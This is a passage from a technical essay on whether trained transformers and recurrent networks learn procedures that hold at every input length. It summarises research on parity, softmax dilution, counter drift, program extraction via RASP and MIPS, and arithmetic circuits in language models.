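Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on random sequences of 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 8 to 128. Their accuracy dropped sharply beyond length 40, while an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, stayed perfect at every length. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that the transformer trained on every position in the test, improved accuracy but did not make it perfect. Untrained positions therefore explain only part of the failure.

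The lookup table probably explains much of the rest. When Liu and colleagues kept the length at 40 and changed the proportion of 1s, accuracy fell as the number of 1s moved away from 20. Fewer than one in 1,000 random 40-symbol sequences has fewer than 10 1s or more than 30, so few complete training sequences had such counts. They propose counting as a hypothesis that fits these results but don't claim to have decoded the whole network.

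If this is right, bounded exhaustive checking has an advantage over random testing in this case. Only about one in a million training sequences begins with twenty 1s, and a random test would rarely include such a run either. A check of all 2,097,150 sequences of up to 20 symbols includes it and might expose the table. But longer training could fill in the entries for all the counts that occur in short sequences, and the network would then pass the check despite having no entries above 40.

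For some tasks, such as tracking how a series of shuffles has rearranged five items, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot work at every input length, whatever its weights. Liu and colleagues prove this for the shuffling task, even if the layers grow moderately wider with length, assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true. On sequences of 100 symbols, their best networks needed 13 layers to exceed 99% accuracy on this task but only two for parity.

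A transformer can take more steps if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back in. Liu and colleagues had the network output the current parity after each symbol and biased its attention toward recent tokens. It then stayed perfectly accurate on longer sequences, though it needed one pass through the network per symbol. Writing down the results without the bias did not help. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) cites more recent designs that run the same layers repeatedly and generalize better to longer inputs. It also cites 2025 work that used theory to correctly predict how many layers a transformer needs for this.

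A tester can see how many layers a network has, but can't tell from that the input length at which it will fail. That length depends on which shortcut the network learned and which cases the shortcut covers. The training length is a sensible guess, but failures can begin below it, as the rare counts show. The failure length is therefore more like a hidden branch in a program than a visible constant.

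### Averages over longer inputs

One attention layer is enough to decide whether a sequence contains more a's than b's. The layer gives each of the *n* positions equal weight, 1/*n*, averages +1 for each a and −1 for each b, and answers yes if the average is positive. With exact arithmetic, this same procedure is correct at every length.

The hardest inputs have one more a than b. The average is then

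((*n* + 1)/2 − (*n* − 1)/2)/*n* = 1/*n*.

If the computer rounds the average to the nearest multiple of 1/1,024, any average within 1/2,048 of zero becomes zero. A lead of one still gives a nonzero average at *n* = 2,047, but it rounds to zero at *n* = 2,049. From that length on, the network gives the same output whether a's or b's lead by one, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. It makes no mistakes on shorter sequences.

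The cut-off depends on the type of rounding. In their theory, Izzo and colleagues round every value of 2⁻ᵖ or less to zero. With *p* = 10, the lead disappears at 1,025 symbols instead. Computers usually store such numbers in floating-point formats, which have finer steps near zero, so 1/*n* on its own would stay above zero for much longer inputs, but it can be lost when the network adds it to a larger number. Between 1 and 2, the standard 16-bit format has steps of 2⁻¹⁰, and bfloat16, a format common in language models, has steps of 2⁻⁷. Adding 1/*n* to 1 therefore has no effect once *n* exceeds 2,048 in the first format or 256 in the second.

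Random tests are poor at finding this flaw. Even at 10,001 symbols, where leads of one and three both round to zero, only about 3% of random sequences have a lead that small. But the number format is public, so the constant that causes the failure is visible, much like the largest integer in the binary search bug. An engineer can also make the failure appear at shorter lengths by rounding more coarsely in a copy of the network. With steps of 1/8, the first failures appear at 17 symbols, where the engineer can check all 131,072 sequences. This works only if the rest of the network still functions with such coarse numbers.

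Averaging also causes problems when the answer depends on a single item. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if all scores lie within a fixed range, every item's share shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores. An item gets its largest possible share when it has the highest score and all the others have the lowest, which gives it

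1 / (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*^−δ).

A transformer cannot avoid this by producing ever larger scores. Its inputs are bounded because its vocabulary is finite, and every layer maps bounded inputs to bounded outputs, so δ has an upper bound that does not depend on *n*.

Veličković and colleagues measured δ in Google's small language model Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across the model's heads, δ ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 and averaged 5.69. A head with the average δ can give one token up to 95% of the weight among 17 tokens, about half among 300 and 7% among 4,000. Typical heads therefore could not single out one token in a text that long, though not every head needs to. The head with the highest δ can still give one token more than 99% of the weight among 4,000.

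They also trained a network with one attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items, then tested it on larger sets. They tried adjusting the temperature, which controls how sharply attention concentrates on the highest scores, based on how spread out the attention was. The table gives average accuracy over ten training runs.

| Items | Original network | With adjusted temperature |
|---|---|---|
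| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The adjustment helps a little, but Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem still applies to it. They suggest several alternatives to standard attention, such as forms that consider only nearby tokens or do not require the shares to add up to one, but note that none has been as successful at scale.

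Singh and colleagues (2026) find the same effect with rotary positions. In their copying task with an offset of one, accuracy fell from 100% at length 12 to 83% at length 48, even though the attention head always gave the right position the most weight. That position's share of the weight, by their fitted formula, fell from about 87% at length 16 to about 54% at length 48. They expect large rotary models to degrade gradually beyond their training length, but their evidence comes from tiny networks on artificial tasks.

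Dilution lowers accuracy gradually, with no size at which the method changes, so it differs from both a constant and a branch. A tester who stays within the training lengths may see nothing wrong. Testing at two or four times those lengths can reveal the start of the decline, and the tester can also measure δ inside the network to estimate how quickly the shares will shrink.

### Counters that drift

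A recurrent network avoids the limit on layers and does not need to average over its input, but small errors in its repeated step can accumulate. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained LSTMs to accept words made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A word with 3 of each is aaabbb. An LSTM can count with its memory cell, which changes at each step by

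*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*u*ₜ.

Here *f*ₜ and *i*ₜ lie between 0 and 1, and *u*ₜ lies between −1 and 1. If *f*ₜ and *i*ₜ are both 1, and *u*ₜ is +1 for every a and −1 for every b, the cell returns to zero exactly when the numbers of a's and b's match. Weiss and colleagues plotted the cell's values and found that the trained network counted this way.

Training brings these values close to 1 but not exactly to 1. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b. After 10 of each, the counter is at 0.1, still close to zero. After 98 of each, it is at 0.98, as much as one missing b would add.

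One LSTM learned to accept words with equal numbers of a's and b's. It was trained on words with up to 100 a's and was right up to 256. Beyond that, it rejected words with equal numbers and accepted words with one extra b, which is what would happen if its counter went up slightly more for each a than it came down for each b. If the network switches its answer when the counter is half a step off, the error was about 0.2% per pair of symbols. On a similar task with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, an LSTM trained on up to 50 of each recognized the words well up to 100 but rejected correct words past 120.

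The first LSTM also scored 100% on 1,000 random words with up to about 200 a's, twice the training length. It had learned to count, but not accurately enough for words with 300 a's, so a tester who stopped at 200 would have missed the failure.

Another recurrent design, the GRU, did worse. Its state values stay between −1 and 1, so it cannot count by adding 1 each time. After training on up to 100 a's, it accepted words with one extra b once they had more than 38 a's. On the three-letter task, it accepted a word with 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's. Checking all 2,197 words with up to 12 of each letter in the right order would catch that error.

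Drift occurs at every step, so it is present even on short inputs that the network answers correctly. No threshold in the code triggers it, and tests of the output cannot detect it early. But an engineer who finds the counter can measure its error after ten symbols and estimate when the count will fail, as Weiss and colleagues' plots suggest. Drift affects parity less, probably because a memory with two settings can return to one of them at every step. That would explain why Liu and colleagues' LSTM stayed perfect on parity.

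### Room for special cases

Liu and colleagues' parity networks have more than ten million weights for a task that needs one bit of memory, and much of that capacity could go to special cases. They point out that a network with few layers can memorize the answer to every possible input of a given length if it is enormously wide. Their own networks could not have done this at length 40, where there are about 10¹² possible inputs. But a network can mix a general method with memorized exceptions, or use different methods for different lengths.

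Training at bounded lengths does not discourage this. The training error depends only on the network's answers to training inputs, so two sets of weights that give the same answers up to length 40 have the same error, even if one of them fails on everything longer. The unused position vectors are the simplest example. Another is a unit that outputs max(0, *n* − 40), where *n* is the current position. It acts like a line of code beginning "if *n* > 40", though no programmer wrote it. The unit outputs zero throughout training, so it has no effect on the error, and training doesn't correct the weights that connect it to the rest of the network. Those weights stay near their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them toward zero. From position 41 on, the unit therefore adds a growing and essentially random amount to the network's calculation.

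An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how a small design change can lead a network to learn a different method. They repeated their copying task with rotary positions but removed the step that turns the scores into shares adding up to one. The new network was right 96% of the time at the training lengths but 7% of the time at length 48, where the standard version was right 100% of the time. Training tests the scores at no more than 16 distances, and the network has 64 numbers to fit them, so many settings fit the training data. The one that training found gave useless scores at other distances. When the shares have to add up to one, raising any item's share lowers all the others, which seems to have led training to a rule that works at any distance.

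No explicit condition marks the length at which a special case of this kind begins. A tester knows only the training length, beyond which training did not correct the network, and the special case may begin at a different length. A network may switch methods at length 12 because short inputs were common in training, or it may keep working correctly past the training length and fail only after length 300. To find where its behavior changes, a tester has to try longer inputs or work out what the weights do.

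## Do trained networks ever learn one procedure for every length?

Small transformers trained on simple tasks sometimes learn one procedure for every length. The most direct evidence comes from *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to turn a trained transformer into a human-readable program. If the program treats every length alike and the network works the way the program does, short tests are informative about the network for the same reason they are informative about a hand-written loop.

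### Writing a transformer's method as a program

In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who also studied the drifting counters in LSTMs, introduced RASP, the small language modelled on transformers. A RASP program works on lists with one entry per input symbol. It starts with two lists, the symbols themselves and their positions. For the input "hello", an example in *Tracr* (2023), these are h, e, l, l, o and 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

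Some operations change every entry separately, such as tripling the position numbers to get 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. They correspond to the calculation that a transformer layer applies to each position on its own. Two other operations together correspond to attention. For each position, `select` picks the positions to draw on, and `aggregate` averages the values found there. This program reverses a word:

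```
mirror = length − 1 − position
s      = select(position, mirror, ==)
output = aggregate(s, symbols)
```

For "hello", `mirror` is 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, so the first position receives the o from position 4, the second receives the l from position 3, and the output is "olleh". The same three lines reverse a word of 5,000 letters. According to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), every RASP program accepts inputs of every length. Not every RASP program is uniform, though, because a programmer can write a line that treats positions after 40 differently.

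Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, so some settings of the weights carry out the same procedure at every length, but training may not find them. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on several tasks and compared their attention with that of the corresponding RASP programs. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the resemblance varied. For reversal, the attention pattern matched only partly.

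Training does produce induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what followed it. Given 7, 2, 9, 4, 2, an induction head predicts 9, because 9 came after the earlier 2. This takes two layers. In the first, every position records the symbol just before it, so the position holding 9 records a 2. In the second, the last position, which holds a 2, finds the position that recorded a 2 and copies the 9 there.

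The first step always looks one place back and the second searches by content, so the method is the same whether the earlier 2 is three places away or 3,000. The search can still weaken on long inputs, because attention spreads over more positions.

### From a trained network back to a program

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with one, two or four layers, on 11 algorithmic tasks, including sorting, copying and finding the most frequent letter, and on 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as all strings with an even number of a's. At every point in a string, the network had to list the symbols that could come next.

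Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested length generalization on inputs of 51 to 150. During training, they shifted the position numbers at random so that every position vector received some training. Untrained position vectors therefore cannot explain the failures they found.

Their method first translates the whole network into a program. The numbers at each position in a transformer are a sum of contributions, and each contribution follows a path through the layers that starts from the symbols, the position numbers or one of the per-position calculations. The translation gives every path its own variable and every comparison between two paths its own line.

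The resulting program computes exactly what the network computes, provided that layer normalization can be simplified. This step rescales the numbers at each position by an amount that depends on those numbers, but the translation needs a fixed amount. Huang and colleagues tested whether each network still worked after this change.

The exact program can be huge. It has 56 lines for a network with one layer and four heads, and 16,201,616 lines for one with four layers and four heads. In this count, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 to 20 to 200 to 2,000. Each of the four heads in the last layer compares every pair of those 2,000 variables, which takes 4 × 2,000² = 16 million lines.

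The next step, pruning, removes whatever the network does not need. Huang and colleagues replace a connection's contribution with a constant, so it no longer carries information about the input, and measure how much the output changes. An automatic search does this for all connections at once, penalizing each connection it keeps and each change in the output. It starts with large components and moves to finer ones, which avoids writing out all 16 million lines.

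Finally, they try to replace the remaining parts with entries from a library of simple operations, such as "the same symbol" or "one place back". They count an extraction as successful if some pruned program matches the network's answers on at least 90% of random inputs up to length 150, and they keep the shortest such program.

On eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, the best network generalized to longer inputs, and Huang and colleagues extracted a program from each. They could not extract one for the other three, which were parity, binary addition and copying strings with many repeats. Of the 17 languages, 14 had a network that generalized, and they extracted programs from nine of those networks. They extracted none for the other three languages. This fits a conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs.

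The program of 16,201,616 lines came from a network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, and pruning reduced the program to three lines. The first line averages all the symbols seen so far, which gives each letter's share of the string. The second uses that share as the letter's score, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. A one-layer network trained on the same task gave an equivalent three-line program. The larger network's pruned program contains no special cases, although that network had much more room for them.

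### The copying program

One of the tasks was to copy a string in which no symbol appears twice. In plain words, the program that Huang and colleagues extracted is:

```
previous = the symbol one position back
match    = positions whose `previous` equals the current symbol
next     = average of the symbols at the positions in `match`
output   = next, or the end marker if nothing else stands out
```

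Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator. The first line records 14 at the position of 23, 23 at the position of 6, and 6 at the position of 9. At the separator, a special rule produces the first symbol, 14. With 14 as the current symbol, `match` finds the position where 14 is recorded, and `next` is the symbol there, 23. The same search leads from 23 to 6 and from 6 to 9. After 9 the original string has ended, and a constant bias toward the end marker determines the output.

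This is an induction head, although the extraction method wasn't set up to look for one. The program never refers to the length of the string, but it depends on the symbols being different from each other, because two copies of 14 would give two matches and an average of two answers.

When strings may repeat symbols but not pairs of symbols, the extracted programs match on the last two symbols instead of one. For the copying task with free repeats, Huang and colleagues used only two symbols so that no short stretch was guaranteed to be unique. Two symbols allow 32 different five-symbol stretches, so every string of 37 or more symbols repeats at least one. A network that matches on the last five symbols must therefore meet ambiguous cases as strings get longer, which may be why none of the networks generalized on this task.

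Another extracted program handles brackets nested up to four deep. It averages all the symbols so far, including a marker that appears once at the start, and so obtains the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker. The current depth is then

depth = (share of opening − share of closing) / (share of marker).

For a string of two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so the depth is 1. The program allows an opening bracket if the depth is below four, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero. All three shares shrink as the string grows, but their ratio still gives the depth. The method works at every length with exact arithmetic, but rounding would eventually break it, as it does for a network that compares the numbers of a's and b's.

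### How far the agreement reaches

A program can agree with its network on 90% of inputs and still fail to match it beyond a certain length. Most of the tests drew lengths evenly from the range up to 150, so a program that always agreed with the network up to length 135 and never beyond it would still reach 90%. Of the 22 extracted programs that Huang and colleagues print, 20 agree with their networks on at least 90% of inputs after the final simplification. Most exceed 90%, and many reach 99% or more. The other two fell to 80% and 86% in that step.

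A program can also be more reliable than its network. When Huang and colleagues replaced a comparison with a library entry, they multiplied the entry by 10,000, which gives the matching position nearly all the attention at any realistic length. The network's own scores are smaller. If the matching position outscored every other by 10, it would receive over 99% of the weight among 150 positions but only half among about 22,000. The program would still copy correctly at that length, but the network might not.

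Some parts of the programs are not rules a reader can check. Library entries replaced only 34% of the comparisons, 30% of the steps that produce output scores and 19% of the per-position calculations. The rest are tables of numbers or pieces of the original network, which Huang and colleagues interpret by looking at sample inputs. Their program for strings with an even number of a's passes the current position and the position of the start marker to a learned calculation. On the sample they show, it allows the string to end at every second position, but a reader cannot tell from the program whether it would do so beyond length 150.

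Other programs contain parts that depend on length. One calculation in the program for brackets nested up to 12 deep favours ending the string when the start marker's share is low, as it is in long strings. A second calculation checks the balance of brackets, and the network was still right on 97% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols. The program for brackets nested two deep gives opening and closing brackets unequal weight. It made no errors up to length 150, but Huang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such weights may cause errors on much longer strings.

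Agreement in answers is also weak evidence that two systems use the same method. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates. They turned each program into 100 transformers, and all 600 were right at least 96% of the time. Only a comparison of the networks' internal values separated the two approaches.

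The extracted programs have stronger support than this, because pruning disables some parts of the network and leaves the rest in place. Each remaining line of a program corresponds to something the network computes, at least until a library entry replaces that line.

### Which networks generalize

For each task, Huang and colleagues trained a network with every combination of settings and kept the one that did best on long inputs. There were 108 combinations, made from three numbers of layers, three numbers of heads, three widths, two learning rates and two dropout rates. The eight successes therefore show that training can produce a general procedure, but not that it usually does.

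For these eight tasks, they also trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting point. The table shows how many were right on more than 90% of inputs of 101 to 150 symbols, and how many yielded a program.

| Task | Generalized, out of 10 | Program extracted | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
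| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Reversing, no repeated symbols | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |

For the first three tasks, training produced a general procedure every time, and nearly always the same one. For counting, it did so in one of ten attempts. The table also shows that extraction and generalization do not always occur together, although some mismatches may come from networks that fell just short of a 90% cut-off.

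Short tests could not have distinguished two of the networks trained on the counting task. Both had one layer, four heads and the same width, and both were right on every test input of up to 50 symbols. They differed in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. At lengths 101 to 150, the network with the smaller learning rate was right 95% of the time, and the other was never right.

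Huang and colleagues also examined six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and failed on long inputs. To test whether extraction had failed only because of the networks' erratic answers on long inputs, they repeated it with inputs of up to 50 symbols. This worked for three of the six. The extracted programs reproduced the networks' answers on short inputs but could not explain their failures on long ones. In the other three, even the correct answers on short inputs came from a calculation too complicated to reduce to a program.

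### When extraction fails

A network may have learned a general procedure even if attempts to extract it fail. Extraction failed for five of the 14 networks that generalized on formal languages, because their behavior changed once layer normalization used a fixed scale. One of the five had learned brackets nested three deep. Networks for depths of two, four and 12 all yielded programs that used similar counts, so the network for depth three may well use a similar method that also relies on layer normalization's variable scale.

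In another of the five cases, the network may have learned a procedure that fails on some strings. The language consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. The network was right on every test input up to length 150, although a theoretical result implies that no program in C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting, can recognize this language. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test strings may not have been hard enough. Strings that end in a long run of 2s would probably be harder, because the network must look past the whole run to find the last 0 or 1, but random strings seldom end that way.

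On two of the three algorithmic tasks without a program, the networks had not mastered even short inputs. The best parity network was right on 94% of inputs at the training lengths, and the best addition network on 50%. A tester would have caught these failures without trying longer inputs.

### Programs from recurrent networks

A recurrent network is already a loop, so only the learned rule inside the loop has to be extracted. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe an automatic method, MIPS, that writes this rule as Python code. They created tasks that turn one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers into a new list, and kept the 62 that their networks learned perfectly. For each task, they searched for the smallest network that got all 65,536 test inputs right.

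MIPS then looks at the values that the network's state takes. For the addition of binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which can stand for two bits. MIPS tabulates how each input moves the state from one cluster to another and searches for the shortest formulas that fit the table. In the addition network, one bit turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the other the carry:

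```
new_digit = carry xor x xor y
new_carry = (carry + x + y > 1)
```

Here *x* and *y* are the next digits of the two numbers, and `xor` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the network reads the digits from the right. It adds 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. Then it adds 1, 0 and the carry, and again writes 0 and carries 1. Finally, it writes the carry, giving 100, or 4. Children learn the same method for column addition. Michaud and colleagues then proved the extracted program correct for binary numbers of any length.

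MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks, including the parity of all the bits so far and a running sum. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that Michaud and colleagues asked to write programs from examples, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, but it failed on the largest number so far, balanced brackets, and addition in bases three to seven.

In some failures, the states were too noisy to give a clean table. In others, such as majority, the network tracked a continuous quantity instead of whole numbers. Michaud and colleagues say that many of the failures were narrow, so these results too are poor evidence that the network had no general procedure.

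The evidence about length is weaker than the proof for the adder might suggest. The network's design guarantees that the same rule applies at every step, and MIPS places its formulas inside a ready-made loop, so the extraction does not discover this. The extraction does provide evidence that the rule is right for every state and input in the test sample, and that the state stays close to a few distinct values on lists of 10 or 20.

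MIPS also removes some of the errors that build up in a real network, because it rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number. Suppose a network multiplies a stored value by 0.995 at every step when it should leave it unchanged. After 20 steps, 90% of the value is left, and after 200 steps only 37%. The extracted program would use 1 instead of 0.995 and keep the value forever. Tests on lists of 20 items might not reveal the difference. The adder is probably safer, because its state returns to one of four clusters at each step, which limits drift.

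The search for the smallest network may also have favoured general procedures. Sixteen of the 62 tasks needed a state of only one number, and none needed more than 81, which leaves little room to store separate answers for particular lengths. Liu and colleagues' parity transformers, by contrast, had over ten million weights.

### Larger models

Huang and colleagues do not claim that their method works on language models. They think a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, since such models train on extremely varied text. But they find it plausible that a language model contains small programs for particular tasks, and cite the induction heads that several studies have found in real models.

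Sun and Toneva offer evidence that one method can recur across models of very different sizes. They studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that Pythia language models of every size use one method for this task, and that GPT-2 models use another. Sun and Toneva compared the numbers inside the models and found the same division. Their similarity score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

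This comparison covers models with about 85 million to 2.9 billion weights, but the task uses only one type of sentence. It therefore supports the idea that a method found in a small model may also be present in a larger one, but it doesn't show that the method handles longer inputs. The best evidence that language models learn a method that does is still the induction head. A model with an induction head may also have other ways of predicting the next word, and the length of the input may affect which one determines the answer.

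## Do trained networks also use methods tied to particular sizes?

Some trained networks do use methods that work only for inputs of certain sizes. Most of the evidence comes from arithmetic, which suits the question because a problem's size is its number of digits. Networks can also be compared with column addition, a single procedure that works for any number of digits. Michaud and colleagues found column addition in their small recurrent adder, but language models, which learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, mostly seem to work differently.

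### Addition in Gemma-2-2b

In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) studied how Gemma-2-2b, a Google language model with about two billion weights, adds two numbers. They sorted the problems by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, which gives 64 types. For each type, they gave the model 1,000 random problems, each preceded by two solved examples of the same type. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and it was higher when the longer number came first.

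Sun and colleagues then measured which attention heads mattered for each type. They ran the model on one problem and stored every head's output. Then they ran it on a second problem with a different answer, replacing one head's output with its stored output from the first. If this made the first problem's answer much more likely, the head was passing on information the model needed. This gave each type a list of scores, one per head, and the researchers compared the lists.

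Sun and colleagues sorted the 64 types into three groups: problems where both numbers have the same length, problems where one number has a single digit, and everything else. One-digit plus one-digit problems had a circuit unlike any other. The researchers suggest that the model recalls these answers from memory and that the circuits for longer numbers use this recall as a step. If so, the model uses a separate method for the smallest problems, much as Java's sort uses insertion sort for arrays of fewer than 32 items.

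Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, repeated the study with a finer measure. It treats the model as a network of more than 79,000 connections, each of which passes the output of one part to another. The circuit for a problem type is a list with one number for every connection *e*,

*c*(*e*) = average of [*L*(model without *e*) − *L*(full model)],

where *L* measures performance and the average runs over problems of that type. "Without *e*" means that the connection carries its values from a different problem of the same type, so it tells the rest of the model nothing about the current one. A connection that the model does not need has an effect near zero.

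To compare two types, Sun ranks the connections by their effect on each type and calculates the rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a connection's two ranks and *N* is the number of connections, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*N*(*N*² − 1)),

provided there are no ties. Suppose that a model had five connections, ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one type and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on another. Four ranks differ by one, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

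Sun counted two types as equivalent if their correlation was at least 0.6. The 64 types then fell into roughly five families.

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Both numbers have the same number of digits | 43 + 90 |
| The numbers differ by one digit | 43 + 907 |
| The second number has a single digit | 439 + 7 |
| The first number is longer | 4,390 + 12 |
| The second number is longer | 12 + 4,390 |

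Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers grew, but it dropped steeply between some neighbouring types in different families, such as six digits plus six and six digits plus seven. Accuracy also differed by more than 20 percentage points between some pairs of types that differ only in which number comes first. Sun argues that a model that had learned *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* would use the same circuit for both orders and do equally well on them.

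### Does a different circuit mean a different method?

The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 all 64 types form one family, which suggests that the model uses some common parts for all addition. By 0.53 the types with a longer first number have separated from those with a longer second number. Most of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79, and as the threshold approaches 1, every type becomes its own family. A plot that uses no threshold and places similar circuits close together shows much the same five groups, so they are probably not an accident of choosing 0.6.

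Rank correlation is also weak here because it counts all 79,000 connections equally. Most of them probably have little effect on addition, so much of their order is noise. This noise would lower all the similarities, but it would not group the types by which number is longer.

The families mostly depend on the relative lengths of the two numbers rather than on length alone. Every family has members among numbers of up to four digits, so a small-scope check of all the sums of such numbers, about 100 million, would exercise all five circuits. According to the abstract of the 2024 study, Gemma uses substantially different computations for four-digit and eight-digit addition, but the study's own grouping puts both in the equal-length group. Neither study therefore shows a model that changes its method at a length too long for short tests to cover.

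Using different circuits can also be harmless, just as a sorting routine that switches methods at some length is correct if both methods are. Sun tested phi-1.5, another small language model, on logical expressions. Adding parentheses to expressions containing only "not" doesn't change the answer, but the model used a different circuit for them and its accuracy dropped by 40%. Parentheses can change the answer when the expression contains "and", so a different circuit is appropriate. The model used one, and its accuracy held steady.

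Two different circuits may even carry out the same procedure. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* on the kind of copying task that induction heads perform, changing only how common the copied tokens are in ordinary text. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but so did circuits found by repeated searches with the same kind of token. Each circuit worked about as well on the other tokens as on its own, and in all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared gave at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

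Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers that did use two methods, copying after one cue and recalling a memorized answer after another. When they tested these models, they found that the circuits computed different things. A comparable test for Gemma would run the circuit for one family on problems from another and check whether accuracy holds. Sun acknowledges that different circuits may implement the same procedure, but thinks the duplication itself is a reason to expect worse generalization.

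The link between circuits and errors in Gemma is also only a correlation, as Sun says, and it was found in one small model from 2024. Longer numbers and unusual layouts could cause both the errors and the change in circuit. The studies show that the model's internal computation varies with the shape of the problem, which column addition would not require, but they don't show what the computation is.

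### Neurons that respond to ranges of numbers

Other researchers have worked out more of the calculation for numbers that fit in a single token. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) found the same broad structure in models with 2.8 to 7 billion weights (*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*). Attention moves information about the two numbers and the operation to the last position, and the separate calculations that later layers perform at that position produce the answer. Stolfo and colleagues used numbers up to 300, because the models split larger ones into several tokens.

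Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined those late calculations in four models, concentrating on Llama3-8B. This model encodes each whole number from 0 to 1,000 as one token, so every problem in the study, such as "226 − 68 =", is four tokens long. The researchers first located the circuit. When they replaced everything outside it with average values, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by its score for the right answer.

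Thousands of neurons carry out the late calculations. Each is a simple unit that responds to some pattern and raises or lowers the scores of certain tokens. Arithmetic needed only about 200 per layer, or 1.5%. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's response to many pairs of numbers and sorted the neurons by pattern. Some respond when one of the numbers lies in a certain range, some when one is even, and some when the two are equal. One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the tokens in that range.

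Several neurons of this kind can together determine an answer that none of them could determine alone. For 226 − 68, the range neuron leaves 31 candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that a second neuron favoured results ending in 8 and a third favoured results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The second would narrow the candidates to 158, 168 and 178, and the third would then leave only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a bag of heuristics. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic.

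The researchers tested this explanation by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit the type by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had a smaller effect on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a given problem brought accuracy close to zero. The same was true at the earliest stage of training when the model could do arithmetic well, so the heuristics did not replace an earlier general procedure.

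Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong matched slightly more heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer a little less support in total. A column adder with a bug fails on a recognizable kind of problem, such as sums that need a carry. In a bag of heuristics, a failure can depend on how strongly dozens of neurons respond to a particular pair of numbers, so a tester may learn little from one failure about the next.

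A neuron for results between 150 and 180 is a size-specific method, since it contributes nothing to a problem whose result is 15,800. The model also reads larger numbers as several tokens and has to write their sum in several steps. There are 501,501 additions of whole numbers with a result of at most 1,000, few enough to test every one. If the model got them all right, that would show that its heuristics cover this range, but none of the tests would involve a number longer than one token. A tester can look up the largest number that fits in one token and choose a scope that goes beyond it. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

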